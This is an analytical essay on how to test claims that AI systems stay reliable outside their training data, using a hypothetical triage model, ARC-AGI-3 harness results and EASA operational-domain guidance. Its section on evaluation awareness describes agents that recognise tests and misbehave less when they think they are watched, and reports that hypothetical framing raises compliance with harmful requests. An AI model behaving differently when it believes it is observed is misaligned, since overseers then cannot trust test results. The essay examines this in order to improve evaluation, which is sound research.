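An out-of-distribution claim about a structured system infers that decisions will stay sound elsewhere because the structure held in training. A proof can replace that inference with a stated assumption, but someone still has to check the assumption. It seems fair to expect whoever makes the claim to provide the evidence, and to expect more of it when others will rely on the claim more. A sceptic who asserts that the system *will* fail on unfamiliar inputs also owes evidence.

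### A test for a geometric triage system

Suppose a company trains a triage system on adults from 40 hospitals. The system places each patient on a curved surface according to how far their vital signs are from normal for their age, so a six-year-old and an adult who are equally ill land close together. The company says this geometry makes the system reliable on patients unlike those in its training data.

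The company should first list the shifts its claim covers. The list might include new hospitals, younger patients and new models of monitor, but exclude new diseases and changes in what counts as urgent. Without such a list, the company could answer any bad result by saying that the claim never covered that case. It should also fix the measure and the pass mark before anyone sees a result, so that it can't pick whichever measure looks best. Here, the system may tell at most 5% of urgent patients to wait and refer at most 10% of all patients to a nurse. Without the second limit, it could pass by referring everyone.

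The testers then hold out whole shift families. They must not use any patient from a held-out hospital, or any reading from a held-out type of monitor, in training or tuning. This rules out the explanation that the system has learned to recognise the sources of its data, which is how a classifier of malicious prompts could score so well on a random split.

Within each family of shifts, the testers increase the severity until the system fails. For age, they might test seventeen-year-olds, then twelve-year-olds, six-year-olds and toddlers. For a monitor, they could add more and more noise. A system that passes on seventeen-year-olds may have faced a shift too mild to matter. A buyer can also use the point of failure to judge how much margin the system has.

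So far the test shows whether the system works on the new patients, but not whether the geometry is the reason. To test that, the company needs a matched baseline, trained on the same data with the same tuning effort and equally accurate on familiar adults. If the system beats this baseline, the win can't be due to better data or general quality. But the geometry contains a table of normal vital signs for children, which the baseline never had, so a fair comparison also requires giving the baseline that table as an ordinary input. If the baseline then performs as well as the system, the advantage came from the table.

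Next, the testers scramble the structure by shuffling which region of the surface goes with which age. They keep the surface itself, the number of weights and the training procedure the same. If the scrambled system does as well as the original, that would suggest the performance comes from a side effect of adding the structure, such as the extra layers or a general restriction on what the network can learn.

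They also include patients for whom the structure is false. A pacemaker can keep a patient's pulse steady however ill the patient is, so distance from the normal range no longer measures urgency as the design assumes. The geometry should make decisions about these patients worse, unless the system abstains. If it makes no difference, the system's decisions may not depend on the geometry.

These invented results show the share of urgent patients whom each system tells to wait, assuming that all the systems hand equally many patients to a nurse:

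| System | Familiar adults | Held-out families | Patients with pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric system | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Matched baseline with the same table | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Geometric system, scrambled | 2% | 9% | 10% |

This pattern would be strong evidence that the geometry helps on the named shifts, and the last column shows its downside. If the scrambled system also scored 4% on the held-out families, the company could still sell a reliable product, but it could no longer credit the geometry for that reliability. Each version needs several training runs, because networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on shifted inputs.

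Finally, the company should pay independent testers to look for failures. Its own staff know what the system handles well and may unintentionally favour those cases. One confirmed failure within the named shifts can refute a claim that the system never fails there. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers looked and how much access they had.

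When a theorem already determines part of the result, as it does for exact rotation symmetry, testing whether the theorem's assumptions hold in the real world is more useful than testing that part of the result.

### How many families are enough

Suppose that the company's system would fail in a share $p$ of all shift families. If testers draw $n$ families independently and at random, the probability that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

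$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good once $n$ is about ten or more. One failure raises the bound, by a similar calculation.

| Families tested | Upper bound if none fails | Upper bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A system that succeeds in all ten settings it is tested on could still fail in a quarter of new settings. Many studies of OOD performance test fewer than ten settings.

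Testing more patients at the same hospital doesn't fix this. Suppose the system works at 80% of new hospitals and fails badly at the other 20%. A tester who goes to one hospital has an 80% chance of picking one where it works, whether they then examine 400 patients or 24,000. The larger sample gives a very precise error rate for that hospital but almost no information about the next one, so the bound stays at 95%. A tester who visits ten hospitals has only an 11% chance of missing the problem.

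Each family needs enough patients to show whether the system passes there. Suppose the testers examine 400 urgent patients per family and pass the system if it tells at most 12 of them to wait. If the system's true error rate in a family were 5%, it would pass there less than 4% of the time. If its true error rate were 1% everywhere, it would pass all 60 families with a probability of about 98%. Allowing for failing families that pass by chance raises the two bounds only slightly, from 26% to 27% and from 4.9% to 5.1%. Beyond 400 patients per family, the money is better spent on testing another family.

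The formula assumes that the tested families are a random sample of the shifts the claim is about. If the company picks 60 teaching hospitals in one country because they were willing to share data, the bound applies at best to hospitals of that sort. It doesn't apply to rural clinics, much less to monitor faults. The families also have to be independent. Sixty hospitals that belong to six chains, each with its own equipment and record system, might count as little more than six families, for which the bound is 39%. For some shifts, random sampling is impossible. Nobody has a list of future pandemics to draw from, so no number of past hospitals can put a statistical bound on how the system will perform in the next pandemic.

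Reusing the test weakens it as well. Suppose the company has twenty versions of its system, and each would fail in 26% of families. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing ten random families by luck. If the versions passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. In practice the chance would be lower, because the versions would face the same families and share many weaknesses. But a company that reports only its best version still can't use the table, and it needs new families for the final test.

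Showing that a structure helps takes fewer families than showing that the system is safe. If the geometric system and its baseline were equally good, the geometric one would do better in all ten families only about once in a thousand tries. So ten families could give fairly strong evidence that the geometry improves on the baseline and still leave open whether the system fails in one hospital out of four. People often cite papers that show an improvement over a baseline as evidence that the system is safe.

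### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. Members of the public can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it isn't just the share of games solved. A language model plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it each frame, sends its moves to the game and controls what it can remember.

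In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model on the same non-public games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

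| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% can't be divided into a fixed share due to the model and a fixed share due to the harness, because the contribution of each depends on the setting of the other. In the table, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Raising the effort from none to maximum adds 27 points in the Standard harness and 2 in the adapter. Scores in the adapter are also so close to 100% that extra reasoning could raise them only slightly, even if it would help more on harder games.

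A change from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same model can't be evidence that the model got better at unfamiliar games. Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, says many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gap.

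OpenAI had already shown that the harness affected Sol's score. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later runs with Astra are consistent with it.

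The right figure depends on the claim. ARC Prize defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface that favours no provider, which suits a comparison of models. The adapter is the better guide for a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's context management, because that customer cares about the whole system. A designer who credits the result to a structure *inside* the model needs a third experiment that keeps the harness fixed and removes the structure.

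A harness is a structure that people build around a model, and some harnesses contain a lot of knowledge about the test. The news site The Decoder reports an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, using a harness written by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, a clear failure of imposed structure to transfer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer if the settings and cost are clearly reported. Memory that persists between turns is useful for almost any long task, so it seems reasonable to treat it differently from a strategy for one game.

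It is also unclear how unfamiliar the ARC-AGI-3 games are to the models tested. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public, and the model reached 30.2%, nearly quadrupling the previous Standard record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less on its predecessor there, and scored below its predecessor on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning says the pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Another possible explanation is that the two sets measure somewhat different skills. Under the triage test, a puzzle collection by another author counts as a new family, but more ARC-AGI-3 games do not, because the developers already know that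 family. Astra's two scores don't show how unfamiliar the games were to Astra.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed mechanics and a definite end, which real environments often lack.

### Agents that can tell when they are in a test

Language-model agents are harder to test than a triage classifier because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI studied *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. They tested the trained models in out-of-distribution environments and found that they misbehaved less, though some failures remained. This is the right kind of experiment for a claim about generalisation, but the result is weaker evidence if the models could tell that they were being tested.

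Here is an invented example. An agent misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests, and it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. The testers will then measure

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%,$$

while the true rate in deployment is about 9.6%. Now suppose that further training makes the agent better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 95% of them, and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The testers would see misbehaviour drop by almost half although users would see no improvement at all.

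The family statistics don't help here because all 60 of the testers' environments are tests, even if their tasks, tools and wording differ. The testers have no samples from environments that aren't tests, which are the ones the shift leads to.

Making test environments more unfamiliar could make it easier for a model to recognize them as tests, because a strange scenario with a dramatic choice in it looks staged. Models that come to associate strange, high-stakes situations with tests may also mistake a real emergency for a test, which would be harmless only if they behave well in tests.

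How good are models at this? Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined 37 models with public weights from seven model families. They found that 24 of the models could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, but the best had an area under the curve of only 0.714. The models' behaviour depended on how a request was framed. When the researchers presented requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. (If the team used the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, about seven of the 140 would be significant by chance.)

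Nayan and colleagues conclude that good behaviour under test conditions is an optimistic upper bound on good behaviour in deployment. Their general point is sound, but these particular effects seem to bias tests in the opposite direction. A model that refuses less when a request looks hypothetical would look *less* safe in an obviously artificial test than in real use. A more cautious conclusion is that awareness of being tested can bias a safety test in either direction, and the size of the bias has to be measured for each model. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's ability to detect tests, the effect on its behaviour and the ease of controlling that effect vary independently, so no single awareness score can show how safe a model is in deployment.

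*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses models' written reasoning to separate the ways a model can think about a test, and finds that they have different consequences. A model that thinks a request is testing its capabilities is more likely to comply, while one that suspects a safety test might well refuse the same request. Two models could therefore mention testing equally often but be biased in opposite directions. Training a model to mention tests less often may remove one kind of remark and leave the other, so the paper recommends reporting how often each kind occurs.

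Some developers now compare tests with real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Beam, a language model, had another model look for remarks about testing in Beam's responses, both in safety tests and in deployment traffic. The rate of such remarks in the safety tests was consistent with the normal rate in deployment, except in tests of attempts to talk the model out of its rules. The comparison is valuable because a rate of, say, 3% in the tests would mean little if nobody knew how often the model makes the same remarks to real users.

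This is useful negative evidence, but it covers only what the model writes down. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or respond to cues that never appear in its written reasoning. Comparing behaviour directly would be more convincing evidence for a claim about reliability. Developers could take real records in which an agent faced a tempting shortcut and check whether it took the shortcut as often as in a matching test. Such records are rare for the worst kinds of misbehaviour, which is why developers build artificial tests.

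### Limiting the claim to an operating domain

Engineers in safety-critical industries state the conditions in which a system may operate, gather evidence that it works in those conditions, and arrange for something else to take over outside them. They rarely try to show that the system works on arbitrary unfamiliar inputs.

European aviation is adapting this approach to machine learning. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks for evidence that a system does its job safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the agency suggests questions that regulators can ask applicants, including where the domain's boundaries lie, what the system should *not* be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones. The amount of evidence should match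 the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies every output, but it does if people act on its outputs without checking them.

EASA's more detailed guidance, from March 2024, distinguishes an *operational domain* for the whole system from an *operational design domain* (ODD) for the machine-learning part. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give examples of ODD limits, such as a range of altitudes, a geographical boundary, certain weather, or flight only between 10 am and 2 pm. During operation, a monitor checks that conditions stay within the limits and match the training distribution.

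The 2024 guidance also introduces *learning assurance*, which means planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the result generalises well enough. EASA admits that this may not be fully possible, because nobody may be able to open the "black box" completely, and asks for separate measures against the remaining risk. It also limits the technology's use in functions where an error could be catastrophic. For supervised learning, it will at first accept no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, because accepted ways to meet some of the requirements don't exist yet. For unsupervised learning, where methods such as bounds on generalisation are even less mature, it restricts components to a low level of criticality.

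Parts of this framework are still proposals. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) also released a third issue of its guidance for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

Stating a domain makes the problem smaller, but the domain can still be enormous. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, say that the guidance requires applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), with no critical gaps. If a domain has ten parameters and testers divide each into ten ranges, there are ten billion combinations. At one test per second, testing them all would take more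 than 300 years. Testers can cover every *pair* of ranges with far fewer tests, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when three unusual conditions coincide. Even testing every combination once leaves most points within each combination untested, so the argument also has to assume that the system's behavior varies smoothly between tested points.

Choosing the parameters is just as hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for setting high-level objectives with limited guidance on how to define the two domains and trace the system's requirements down to the network. A monitor checks only the parameters used to define the domain, so if those are altitude, light and weather, it won't flag a new type of drone that looks like a bird on radar.

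A claim that relies on a fallback also needs evidence that the fallback works. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and that the role has to include training, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover. A pilot who gets an alert two seconds before a collision has too little time to use the fallback.

For the triage company, this approach would replace a broad claim about unfamiliar patients with a narrower one. The system may decide for patients aged 18 to 90 without a pacemaker, at hospitals with approved monitors. Everyone else goes to a nurse, and the hospital has to show that it has enough nurses for that. The company can then test families from inside the domain, where random sampling is at least possible. If the geometry carries over to children, the company can show this on held-out groups of children and ask to extend the domain to them.

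The checks on age, pacemakers and monitors will still pass every adult who arrives with a new virus. To catch a change like that, the hospital has to compare the system's decisions with what later happened to the patients. It will therefore learn of the change only after some decisions have turned out badly. How many depends mostly on how quickly the hospital gets the results and how often someone reviews them.
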